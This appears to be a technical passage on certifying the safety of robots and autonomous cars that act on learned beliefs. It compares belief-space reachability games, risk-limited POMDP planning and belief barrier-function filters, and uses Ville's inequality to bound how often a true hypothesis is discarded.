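| Probability of "pedestrian" | Types to guard against | Velocity across the road |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Segway rider | −8 to 0 m/s |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Both | −8 to 2 m/s |
| Above 0.8 | Pedestrian | −2 to 2 m/s |

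A threshold that is too high can discard every hypothesis. If the nine destinations in the larger pedestrian simulation are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.11, so a threshold of 0.2 would leave none. With $n$ hypotheses, a common threshold must be at most $1/n$ to guarantee that at least one remains. Hu and colleagues use 0.05 for destinations, which meets this condition. They suggest choosing the value by testing the inference on a large dataset, or by taking it from a "contract" with the supplier of the prediction software.

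In symbols, the inference hypothesis is $u^o_t \in \widehat{\mathcal{U}}^o(z_t)$ at every step. It assumes that the evidence arrives before the action, since the car's belief doesn't restrict what people do. For example, somebody who is going to run across a highway first has to walk up to it, and the software should have noticed by then. In the worked example, the extra 0.6 metres came from the 0.3 seconds in which the software didn't yet allow for a pedestrian. A pedestrian whom it had mistaken for a Segway rider could have turned back at once.

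The belief-space Isaacs equation puts the inferred set in place of the fixed one and the joint state in place of the physical state:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\, g(z),\ \max\big\{\, \ell(z),\ \max_{u^e} \min_{u^o \in\, \widehat{\mathcal{U}}^o(z),\, w,\, v} V\big(F(z,u^e,u^o,w,v)\big) \big\} \Big\}.$$

The function $F$ updates the physical state and the belief together. Disturbances to the motion, $w$, and sensor errors, $v$, also take their worst values within stated limits. The margin $g$ and the destination $\ell$ still depend only on the physical part of $z$, because a wrong belief is not a failure in itself.

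Every action by the other person now moves them and changes the car's belief about them, which changes what the analysis will let them do next. Standing still beside the lane is physically harmless, but it makes the pedestrian hypothesis plausible again. The car's actions also affect the belief. In one trial, the person hid their type for 4.4 seconds by alternating between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements. The car then steered left. The person had to move backwards to stay in its way, which only a pedestrian can do, and the car turned right and passed in front of them.

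Hu and colleagues show that if the other agent's action lies in the inferred set at every step, then from any joint state with $V(z) \ge 0$ the car has a strategy that reaches the destination and never enters the failure set. The strategy is to take the maximising action in the equation.

The proposition holds even if the belief is wrong, as long as some hypothesis above its threshold permits the action. For example, if the software assigns a probability of 0.95 to a Segway rider being a pedestrian, the guarantee still holds when the rider moves forward at 1.5 metres per second, because a pedestrian could do the same. This condition is much weaker than correct identification and easier to check against recorded data.

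With a threshold of zero, every hypothesis qualifies, whatever the belief is. The belief doesn't affect anything else in the equation, so joint states with the same physical state have the same value, and the result is the fixed worst case. Raising the threshold can only remove actions from the minimum, so it never lowers a value. Every state that is safe under the fixed worst case therefore stays safe, and some other states become safe too.

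How well the analysis prepares for a discarded hypothesis to return depends on the likelihoods. In the smaller simulation, Hu and colleagues use two bell curves of equal width, centred on the middle of each range, at 0 and −4 metres per second. The curves cross at −2, the fastest a pedestrian can go. Any movement a pedestrian can make is therefore at least as likely from a pedestrian as from a Segway rider, so, sensor error aside, it is never evidence for a Segway. Once "Segway" has fallen below 0.2, only a movement that breaks the inference hypothesis can bring it back. The analysis never considers such movements, so it makes no allowance for them. A certifier should ask, for each discarded hypothesis, whether any permitted action can revive it. If none can, the hypothesis is permanently excluded from the proof once it falls below the threshold.

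### Results with an exact solution

The smaller simulation has a joint state of five numbers: three for the car, one for the person and one for the belief. That is few enough to compute on a grid, so the proposition applies up to the grid's resolution. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 random encounters and compared four policies. The optimistic policy is the purest example of a replaced bound and guards only against the currently most probable type. The contingency policy discards hypotheses with probability below 0.2 and guards against the rest.

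| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Mean time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11.0% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Fixed worst case | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

While the inference hypothesis holds, the Deception Game is as safe as the fixed worst case and about a quarter faster. It is only 0.24 seconds slower than the optimistic policy, which fails in one encounter out of nine. This is the clearest evidence that a belief-conditioned guarantee can be worth having, because neither the Deception Game nor the fixed worst case failed in 1,000 trials, and proofs support both results.

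In the last two columns, the person could also take actions from types with a probability as low as 0.05. This mild violation of the hypothesis was enough to cause 33 failures for the policy that anticipates future updates. The contingency policy, which simply discards unlikely types, had 37, and a difference of four in 1,000 is too small to mean much. So once the hypothesis failed, anticipating updates gave almost no advantage. The fixed worst case still had no failures, because its larger set still included the person's actions.

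### Results with neural networks

The larger simulation has 18 numbers in its joint state: seven physical ones, two probabilities for the type of person and nine for the destination. A grid cannot cover that many dimensions, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks against each other, as they did for the intersection. The fixed worst-case policy in the comparison is also a neural network.

They tested each policy in 1,000 encounters with each of four simulated people. The first is an adversary that exploits the car's belief but has to keep to the inferred set. The second is the same adversary without that restriction. The third is an adversary trained without reference to beliefs, and the fourth heads somewhat erratically for a destination. The table lists failures first, followed in brackets by unfinished runs, which include the failures and the runs that took longer than 10 seconds.

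| Simulated person | Optimistic | Contingency | Fixed worst case | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, hypothesis holds | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Adversary, unrestricted | 62.5% (62.5%) | 51.3% (53.6%) | 8.1% (84.4%) | 36.4% (36.4%) |
| Adversary without beliefs | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Heading for a destination | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

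In three of the four rows, the Deception Game is both the safest policy and the one that finishes most often. In the second row, it fails on 364 of 1,000 trips, against 81 for the fixed worst case, but it completes the other 636 safely, against 156. Someone who mainly wants to get across the road might therefore still prefer it. A certifier would look at the failures and ask who might have a reason to behave like the adversary in that row. Few pedestrians do, but a system that faces fraudsters or hackers should expect such behaviour.

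The policy in the fixed worst-case column can't be the one the theory describes. A true worst-case policy that starts in its safe set never fails while the person stays within the permitted actions, but this one failed in 22.3 percent of runs. It also failed more often against the restricted adversary than against the unrestricted one, which had all the same options and more. An ideal adversary can't do worse with more options, but the adversary here was also a learned policy, and it had trained against a different car. The comparison of 5.7 with 22.3 percent is therefore between two approximations, and it doesn't show that guarding against everything is more dangerous than guarding against less.

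Some of those failures may not be collisions with the person, because leaving the road also counts as a failure. In Hu and colleagues' separate intersection tests, the car using the fixed worst-case policy swerved so hard to avoid the other car that it crossed the edge of the road.

Hu reports the comparison with the restricted adversary again in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, giving safe rates of 94.3 and 77.7 percent, which match the earlier failure rates of 5.7 and 22.3 percent. The completion rates, 99.8 and 37.6 percent, look different because that paper counts only runs over the time limit as unfinished. Taking the failures out of the bracketed figures above gives the same completion rates to within rounding, so this looks like the original experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The later paper omits the result for the unrestricted adversary, which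 was the least favourable.

### Why the neural versions carry no proof

The short proof from earlier requires the Isaacs equation to hold at every state. Training reduces the error only at the states it visits, and near the edge of the safe set a small error can give a positive value to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

Finding the minimum over the other person's actions is another difficulty. On a grid, the computer can try every action, but in training a second network proposes one. If that network overlooks the most harmful action, the computed value is too high, and the training record will not show the error. Hu and colleagues also trained on a slightly different version of the equation, which discounts the future. These difficulties apply equally to their fixed worst-case network.

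Paudel and Borquez give some idea of the size of such errors. For their pursuit problem, they trained a network on a six-number state and compared it with a grid solution on a slice where the problem reduces to four numbers. The network marked about 4 to 9 percent of the grid's unsafe set as safe. The problem was well-behaved, and the slice was the only part anyone could check against a grid.

Three methods can recover part of the guarantee. The value never exceeds the present margin $g$, because the equation takes the minimum of $g$ and another term. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) therefore computes the margin directly and has the network learn only the amount to subtract, which can't be negative. However inaccurate the network is, it can't mark the inside of a known obstacle as safe, but it may still approve a state from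 which a collision is unavoidable. *From Gambits to Assurances* (Hu, 2025) suggests treating the network as untrusted and checking it at runtime against an outer bound on the states it could lead to. The third method is to test the finished filter statistically.

### How far exact computation reaches

The obstacle to exact solutions is the size of the grid. With 31 points for each number in the state, a four-number problem has about 920,000 cells. The crossing with eight numbers has about 850 billion, so one copy of $V$ takes 3.4 terabytes at four bytes per cell. Hu puts the practical limit for grids at about seven numbers.

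Weekly and Bayen's fast solver doesn't change this, as they acknowledge. It solves the four-number problem in 16 milliseconds at 31 points per number, but takes 0.22 seconds at 51 points. Adding a fifth number at the same resolution would multiply the cells by 51, so solving the problem would take at least 11 seconds. For a belief-conditioned guarantee, speed matters less than size, because the belief is already one of the coordinates. The developer solves the problem once before deployment, and the car then looks up the value for its current state and belief. The developer needs to solve it again only if the learning rule, the thresholds or the equations of motion change.

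Even with exact methods, the certifier must check the solver's settings, because they can change the result. On their four-number problem, Weekly and Bayen's solver found an unsafe set 7.1 to 7.5 percent smaller than a widely used reference program did. An unsafe set that is too small is dangerous because it leaves out states that are unsafe. The gap came from two settings, one of which controls how the calculation treats the edge of the grid. With both settings matched, the programs agreed to within 0.6 percent. A certificate that cites a grid solution should therefore state the settings and resolution, and treat a thin band along the unsafe set's boundary as unsafe.

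For larger states, work in 2026 has gone in two directions, one of which is to learn value functions better. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns them more stably than earlier learning methods, on test problems with up to 80 numbers in the state. The learned value functions are still approximations, so the objections to neural filters apply to them too.

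Forward reachability, the other direction, takes a policy as given instead of searching for the best one, and computes an outer bound on all the states it could lead to. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) does this for six linked drones, whose joint state has 72 numbers, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. On the position coordinates, its bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled runs, which is tight enough to be useful. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) handle systems whose equations of motion are unknown. They learn a model from data, put statistical error bounds around its predictions and check whether the resulting sets stay safe. The guarantee holds with a stated probability and for a limited number of steps.

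In traffic, forward bounds can rule out more road than necessary. Hu and colleagues object that planners often compute everywhere the other person could go and avoid all of it, ignoring the car's ability to react on the way. Over two seconds, such a planner treats 16 metres of road as blocked by a person who might be on a Segway, even if the car could stop at any point during the first second.

A certifier who needs a proof for a learning system today will probably have to accept a small model. Two hypotheses add only one number to the physical state, so a simplified car and one pedestrian fit easily on a grid. Every further hypothesis adds another number, and the nine destinations alone made the crossing too large to compute. With a small model, the developer then has to show that it allows for everything the real car and the real person can do.

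## Planning over beliefs with a limit on risk

Reachability analysis treats every permitted action alike, however improbable. A planner that works with beliefs weighs each possibility by its probability, so it can accept a small chance of failure and reject a larger one.

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a walkway that may be damaged. The prior probability of damage is 0.1, a damaged walkway always collapses under the robot, and the operator accepts a risk of at most 0.05. Crossing at once has a risk of 0.1, so the limit forbids it. But the robot has time for one scan first, and the scan gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is damage. The four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

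| | Clear reading | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Walkway damaged | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Walkway intact | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The probability of a clear reading is 0.82, of which 0.01 comes from damaged walkways. A clear reading therefore lowers the probability of damage to 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012, while an alarm raises it to 0.5. If the robot crosses only after a clear reading, it falls in 1 percent of all cases, which is well within the limit.

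### Treating the belief as a state

The standard description of such a problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. As Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) define it in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, it has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of observations. It also needs the probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ moves the world from state $s$ to $s'$, the probability $O(o \mid s',a)$ of then observing $o$, a reward $R(s,a)$, a starting belief and a horizon, which is the number of steps to plan for. After each action and observation, the new belief is

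$$b_{a,o}(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'',a)\sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}.$$

The inner sum moves the old belief forward one step, and the rest is Bayes' rule. Scanning doesn't alter the walkway, so for that action the inner sum leaves the belief unchanged.

The belief contains everything that past actions and observations reveal about the hidden state. The planner can therefore treat it as a state in its own right, which leaves an ordinary decision process with nothing hidden. With $k$ steps left, the value of a belief is

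$$V_k(b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_{s} b(s) R(s,a) + \sum_{o} P(o \mid b,a)\, V_{k-1}(b_{a,o}) \Big].$$

The belief-space Isaacs equation has a similar structure, but it takes the worst case where this one takes an average.

Sometimes the robot can see the state but doesn't know the model, meaning the probabilities in $T$. The *Bayes-adaptive* decision process handles this with a belief over models. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, the belief changes after every transition the system observes. A robot that doesn't know how often its wheels slip on a new floor might start as if it had already seen one slip and one firm grip. After eight more grips, it puts the chance of a slip at 1 in 10. The two counts represent its belief, and the planner can work out in advance how each possible outcome would change them.

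### What a scan is worth

Say a delivery earns 10 points, a fall costs 100 and the scan costs 1. If $h$ is the probability of damage, the sensible plans have these values:

| Plan | Value | Value at $h = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | $10 - 110h$ | −1 |
| Scan, then cross if clear | $8 - 19h$ | 6.1 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

The scan makes the job worth doing when it otherwise would not be. Scanning is the best choice when $h$ is between about 0.022 and 0.42. Below that range, the robot is confident enough to cross without scanning, and above it, a clear reading would be too weak to help. The planner needs no exploration bonus, because it explores only when the information improves the expected result.

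The scan has no physical effect, but many informative actions do. A robot may have to push an object to find out how heavy it is, which also moves the object. Engineers call it *dual control* when actions are chosen for both their physical effects and the information they provide. The car that steered left and so exposed a disguised pedestrian is an example from the worst-case setting.

### Whose risk the limit covers

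A penalty for falling doesn't set a limit on the risk. If the penalty were 20 points instead of 100, crossing at once would score 7 points on average and scanning first would score 6.9, so the planner would skip the scan, leaving a 10 percent chance of a fall.

A *chance constraint* limits risk directly by requiring the probability of failure to stay below a stated number. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, object that planners typically limit the risk at each time step separately rather than over the whole task. If each of 100 steps carried an independent 1 percent risk of failure, the robot would complete them all only 37 percent of the time.

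Even a limit on the whole task can permit strange behaviour if it applies on average over the prior. Crossing after a clear reading uses only 0.01 of the permitted 0.05. A planner that maximises deliveries will use the other 0.04 if it can, for example by also crossing after 44 percent of alarms, when the walkway is as likely to be damaged as not. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) shows that the conventional chance constraint is an average over the beliefs that the observations may produce, and proposes constraining each belief instead. With a limit of 0.05 on each belief, the robot could cross when the probability of damage is 0.012 but not when it is 0.5.

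Neither version limits the risk in the world where the walkway is damaged. In that world the scan misses the damage one time in ten, so the risk is 0.1, twice the limit. The average risk is low mainly because most walkways are intact. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, warn that optimising an average under an arbitrary prior can hide poor behaviour in one of the candidate worlds, so they look for a single policy that does well in all of them. Bovy and colleagues give the example of experts who disagree about how an endangered bird population behaves, when nobody has good grounds for saying how likely each expert is to be right.

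The table compares six plans for the walkway, assuming that the errors in any second scan are independent of those in the first.

| Plan | Average risk | Risk if damaged | Deliveries if intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 0.1 | 1 | 100% |
| Cross if clear, and after 44% of alarms | 0.05 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Cross if clear | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |
| If clear, cross half the time | 0.005 | 0.05 | 45% |
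| Cross after two clear scans | 0.001 | 0.01 | 81% |
| Never cross | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A limit of 0.05 in every world rules out the first three plans. With only one scan, the robot can meet the limit and still make some deliveries only by tossing a coin. Brice and colleagues show that the best policy for such problems may have to randomise, although with $n$ possible worlds it never needs to mix more than $n$ deterministic policies. A certifier may find the coin toss unconvincing, because it makes the robot cross less often without making it any safer once it is on the walkway. The second scan is much better if its errors are independent of the first scan's, but a smudge on the lens would probably spoil both readings.

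A fixed worst-case guarantee allows only the last plan, because damage and a wrong reading both remain possible after any number of scans. The worst-case game over beliefs, with a threshold of 0.05, would let the robot cross after one clear reading, but its guarantee would not hold in the 1 percent of cases where the reading was wrong.

Risk limits that hold on average are common in current work, though the average isn't always over a prior. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) guarantees a success rate over planning problems drawn from an unknown distribution. An operator who always sends the robot to the same difficult building can't assume the rate applies there.

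### How much a computer can solve

The walkway example has few enough plans to list in a table. But with two actions and two possible observations at each step, a plan for five decisions specifies 31 choices, so there are about 2 billion plans. For ten decisions, there are $2^{1023}$ plans.

Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but the problem is still hard. Solving a POMDP exactly over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but every known method can take exponentially long. Brice and colleagues prove that requiring one policy for several possible worlds leaves the problem in the same class. Over an infinite horizon, the exact value is undecidable, so no algorithm can compute it for every POMDP.

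Planning can be even harder when success must be certain. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) considers policies that reach their target with probability 1 in every possible world. Deciding whether such a policy exists for a POMDP is EXPTIME-complete, so the running time must grow exponentially in the worst case. If the robot can see the state and only the world is unknown, an algorithm can decide this using polynomial memory.

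Approximate planners can still give guarantees. Heuristic search value iteration, which Bovy and colleagues adapt to several worlds, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value and searches until the gap between them at the starting belief is smaller than a chosen amount. A safety certificate must rely on the upper bound on risk. An estimated risk of 0.04 with a possible error of 0.02 is not enough to certify a limit of 0.05, because the true risk could be 0.06.

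Larger problems need planners that represent the belief with a sample of possible states, called particles. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) bounds the gap between such a planner's estimates and the true value. It measures risk by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of cases. After a clear reading, the walkway's average cost is 1.2 points, but its CVaR over the worst 5 percent is about 24. Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR distinguishes a fall that scratches the robot from one that destroys it.

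The bounds hold only with some probability, and the chances of error add up quickly. In *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026), each estimate in the tree of future beliefs may fail with probability $\delta$. With five steps and ten branches at each, these probabilities sum to $11{,}111\,\delta$, before accounting for the choice between actions. To keep the total below 1 percent, each estimate's chance of failing must be less than one in a million.

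### Learning first, then acting

Lew and colleagues consider it computationally intractable to optimise exploration and the task together, so they separate the two. Their robot first checks whether it can reach its goal safely under its current model. If it can't, it makes a manoeuvre that gathers information and returns it to a region where a known controller keeps it safe. It then updates its model and checks again.

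In a simulation of 250 randomised problems, a floating robot was attached to a cargo of unknown mass and balance. The robot needed 2.3 exploratory manoeuvres on average and finished safely in 93.2 percent of runs, above the guaranteed 90 percent. A planner that used the average cargo and ignored the uncertainty about it succeeded in 19.6 percent. With noisier motion, the success rates were 90.0 percent for the first planner and 37.2 percent for the second.

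The safety guarantee covers the whole task, however long it takes, even if the goal is unreachable. It holds because the method builds a set of model parameters that, with high probability, contains the true ones at all future times, and then plans against every member of the set, much as reachability analysis does. But the guarantee requires a safe region to start from, a neural network that can represent the true motion exactly, and a prior wide enough for nearly all cargoes. Half of the permitted 10 percent covers cargoes that the prior describes badly, so this guarantee too is an average and may not hold for a particular unusual cargo. The software also approximates the reachable states by sampling, which Lew and colleagues suspect caused most of the failures in the low-noise runs.

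### Filters that act on the belief

A safety filter can enforce a risk limit without solving the whole planning problem. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function $h(x)$ that is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. A simple version allows only actions for which

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

If $h$ is the distance to a cliff and $\gamma$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 10 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only 1 metre per second from 1 metre away. It can go near the edge but not over it, provided its brakes can always slow it as quickly as the rule requires.

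This rule assumes that the robot knows where it is. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023) applies the same idea to the belief, so that the safety filter keeps the robot in the safe region with a chosen confidence. In tests on a quadrotor drone that tracked its position with a Kalman filter, the safety filter could correct the controls up to 1,000 times a second. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the method to moving obstacles, with a guarantee that holds despite a stated amount of error in the obstacle's distribution.

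Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, combine a barrier function with reachability analysis. They ran 500 simulations in which they knew the true state, recorded the largest estimation error in each run and took the 476th smallest of these errors. A new run under the same conditions has at least a 95 percent chance of staying within that error. Their filter enlarges every obstacle to account for it and also allows for errors growing between measurements. In their example, the filter guarantees at least a 95 percent chance of avoiding the obstacles for the whole 5 seconds.

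The 95 percent is an average over runs, and a developer can obtain it only if they can record the true state during testing. The state needs no more variables than in ordinary reachability analysis, which is an advantage over adding the belief to it. But the error margin is the same in every run, so it doesn't shrink when the robot moves to a place where it could see better.

### Searching for information under a filter

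*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) gives the robot that credit. It considers robots that have to reach a goal and avoid danger without knowing exactly where they are. An ordinary controller steers the robot toward the goal as if the average of the particles were its true position, a second controller seeks information, and a belief barrier function corrects the result.

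The information controller uses a *belief control Lyapunov function*, whose value is positive while the robot is too uncertain about its position. As long as the value is positive, the controller must choose actions that lower it, on average, at every step. Among these actions, it picks the one closest to the direct route. The researchers trained the function by reinforcement learning.

Suppose the safety filter's belief consists of 8,000 particles and the permitted risk between two sensor readings is 1 percent. The filter ranks the particles by how close each has come to danger since the last reading. It then ignores the 79 that came closest and finds the smallest correction that keeps the other 7,921 safe. If the true position is a random draw from the same distribution as the particles, it falls among the ignored ones at most 1 percent of the time.

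In one test, the robot starts somewhere on a line between −10 and 10 and has to stop near 0. Everything from 10 upwards is unsafe, and the sensor works best at that edge. In the other test, the robot moves in two dimensions and can measure only its distance from an antenna. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal without entering the unsafe area, and each figure comes from 100 runs.

| Controller | Success on the line | Success with the antenna |
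|---|---|---|
| Best tree-search planner | 56% | 0% |
| Goal controller and filter | 51% | 5% |
| Goal and information controllers, no filter | 3% | 40% |
| All three parts | 99% | 95% |

The third row shows why an information-seeking robot needs a filter. Without one, the robot on the line nearly always went over the edge in search of a better reading. The gap to the tree-search planners is harder to interpret because they optimised a different objective, with distance to the goal as the reward and a limit on expected cost. The full method also ran on a floating robot that located itself by bumping into walls. The filter handled 8,000 particles 50 times a second.

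The proof covers less than these results suggest. It requires a barrier function that would work if the position were known, particles that are independent draws from the true belief, and an action at every moment that keeps all the selected particles safe at once. It also assumes that a sensor reading never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. This last assumption is the most worrying for a system that learns, because such jumps are much of what makes learning dangerous. An alarm on the walkway, for example, raises the probability of damage from 0.1 to 0.5. Vahs and colleagues report that they never saw a reading make a safe belief unsafe in their tests.

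The guarantee also weakens with every reading. If the risk between readings is at most $\bar\delta$, the robot stays safe over $M$ readings with probability at least $(1-\bar\delta)^M$. Ten seconds at five readings a second give 50 readings, so a limit of 1 percent per interval guarantees only a 60.5 percent chance of staying safe throughout. In a simulated version of the wall-bumping task, the researchers had to allow 10 percent per interval because the robot would otherwise not have moved. That limit guarantees only a 0.5 percent chance of staying safe for a full run. The robot stayed safe in up to 97 of 100 runs, so a certifier would learn far more about that task from the runs than from the proof.

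To guarantee 95 percent safety over 50 readings, the risk limit per interval has to be $1 - 0.95^{1/50}$, about 0.1 percent, which requires at least 975 particles. The general formula is $1-(1-\delta_a)^{1/M}$, where $\delta_a$ is the permitted overall risk. The paper incorrectly gives it as $1-\delta_a^{1/M}$, which sets the limit at 5.8 percent per interval and guarantees only 5 percent safety.

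No formal check covers the learned information function. In a toy problem with two particles, the function decreased as required in 98.2 percent of 10,000 sampled beliefs. An error in it should mostly just slow the robot down, since the filter has final control over every action. The function and the filter can also conflict, leaving the robot safe but stuck. Trying another informative direction solved this in one simulated case, but nobody has proved that it always will.

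### Compared with reachability

Planning over beliefs is attractive mainly because it can approve useful work that a worst-case rule forbids and estimate the risk of that work. It also gives the system a reason to gather information before acting. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) calls the Bayes-adaptive approach more balanced and practical than planning for extreme scenarios. The filters can also handle far larger beliefs, using thousands of particles, while an exact reachability grid can handle only about seven numbers.

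However, all of this depends on probabilities that somebody has to supply. If half of all walkways were damaged instead of a tenth, the average risk of crossing after a clear reading would rise from 0.01 to 0.05. The risk on a damaged walkway would still be 0.1, because it depends only on the scan. A certificate should therefore state the risk in each world as well as the average, even if the limit applies only to the average.

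Opponents are a more serious difficulty. Someone who gains from misleading the robot may tamper with the scan, and a 90 percent accuracy measured without tampering then no longer applies. Reachability analysis needs only a bound on what the opponent can do, which is usually easier to justify than a probability for what they will do.

Small risks accumulate over a robot's working life as well as over the steps of one task, so whoever sets a risk limit has to state whether it applies to one crossing, one robot or a whole fleet.

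## Testing whether the beliefs can be relied on

Both the Deception Game and a planner with a risk limit stop guarding against hypotheses to which they assign a low enough probability, so their guarantees may not hold if one of those hypotheses is true. The certifier therefore needs to know how often the system will ignore the true hypothesis, and how often that leads to a failure.

### How often the truth falls below the threshold

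If the observation model is right, Bayes' rule limits how often this happens. In the crossing example, a slow step has probability 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a Segway rider, so any other movement has probability 0.6 for a pedestrian and 0.9 for a rider. Suppose the person is a pedestrian and the car starts with even odds. A slow step divides the odds against the truth by 4, and any other movement multiplies them by 1.5. The average odds against the truth after one step are $0.4 \times 0.25 + 0.6 \times 1.5 = 1$, the same as at the start.

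The odds against the truth never rise on average under any correct observation model. Let $O_t$ be those odds at time $t$, and let $p_T(y)$ and $p_F(y)$ be the probabilities of the next observation $y$ if the true hypothesis holds and if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[O_{t+1}] = \sum_y p_T(y)\,\frac{p_F(y)}{p_T(y)}\,O_t = O_t \sum_y p_F(y) \le O_t.$$

The true probabilities cancel, and the false ones add up to at most 1. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) uses the same cancellation. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a *supermartingale*. *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, applies to any supermartingale that is never negative. If such a supermartingale starts at $O_0$, the probability that it ever reaches a level $c$ is at most $O_0/c$.

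*SCARCE* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose an observer follows the odds and stops as soon as they reach $c$. The average odds at stopping are still at most $O_0$. The runs that reach $c$ contribute at least $c$ times their probability to that average, and the other runs can't contribute less than zero. So the probability of reaching $c$ is at most $O_0/c$.

If the true hypothesis has prior $b$, the odds against it start at $(1-b)/b$. Its probability is $e$ or less exactly when those odds are at least $(1-e)/e$. Ville's inequality therefore gives

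$$P(\text{the truth ever falls to } e \text{ or below}) \;\le\; \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{e}{1-e}.$$

Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, derives the same formula in a different way and credits it to a 1963 paper by D. Kerridge. Fowlie stresses that the bound doesn't depend on when the observer stops, so it's the same whether a car observes for a second or an hour.

| Prior on the truth | Threshold | Bound on the chance of setting the truth aside |
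|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 1/9 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| 1/9 | 0.00125 | 0.01 |

The last two rows correspond to nine equally likely destinations. With Hu and colleagues' threshold of 0.05, the bound is too weak to be very useful. Lowering the threshold to 0.00125 fixes that, but the car then takes much longer to rule anything out.

The bound can turn the Deception Game's conditional proof into a probability. The inference hypothesis holds as long as the probability of the true hypothesis stays above the threshold, because the true hypothesis then allows whatever the person does next. With an exact solution, an even prior and a threshold of 0.05, the car therefore stays safe in at least 94.7 percent of encounters, however long they last. This guarantee requires people of each type to make each movement as often as the observation model assumes,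 which is a much stronger condition than staying within a speed limit.

The real chance of setting the truth aside is usually below the bound, because the odds tend to jump past the level instead of landing on it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña and Lv, 2026) gives an exact formula for the difference, which a certifier can use to narrow the range with a short calculation. In the crossing example with a threshold of 0.2, the odds against the truth have to reach 4. The quickest way is four movements in a row without a slow step, which takes the odds to 5.06 and has probability $0.6^4$, or 0.13. Those runs contribute 0.66 to the average value of 1, leaving 0.34 for all other runs. By Ville's inequality, the other runs can add at most $0.34/4$, or 0.09, to the probability, so the true figure is between 0.13 and 0.22. Following more steps puts it at about 0.20.

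### When the bound doesn't apply

The truth may not be on the list of hypotheses. In that case, as data accumulate, a belief updated by Bayes' rule generally settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth in a particular statistical sense, according to the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026). More data generally doesn't remove the effect of a wrong model, though it does reduce the influence of a bad prior.

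Sometimes the belief doesn't settle. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. If the hypotheses put the chance of heads at 80 and 20 percent, each toss changes the odds between them by a factor of 4. After 100 tosses, a surplus of ten heads or ten tails is not unusual, and it produces odds of about a million to one. The learner keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, so a high probability is no evidence that its list of hypotheses is complete.

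For the car, whether the guarantee holds depends on which movements the closest hypothesis permits. If the software takes a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second for a Segway rider, the guarantee still holds, because that hypothesis allows speeds up to 8. But if the cyclist first walks the bicycle to the kerb, the software may become confident that they are a pedestrian and allow for only 2 metres per second when they get on and ride. The designer can add a hypothesis for "anything else" that permits every physically possible movement. However, the designer must also give it a likelihood, and if its probability never falls below the threshold, the car will again have to plan for the fixed worst case.

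A wrong observation model can mislead the system even when the truth is among the states it considers. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) gives an example in which the learner misreads the most common signal in the true state as evidence for another state. The learner then becomes certain of the wrong state, and more data makes this happen sooner.

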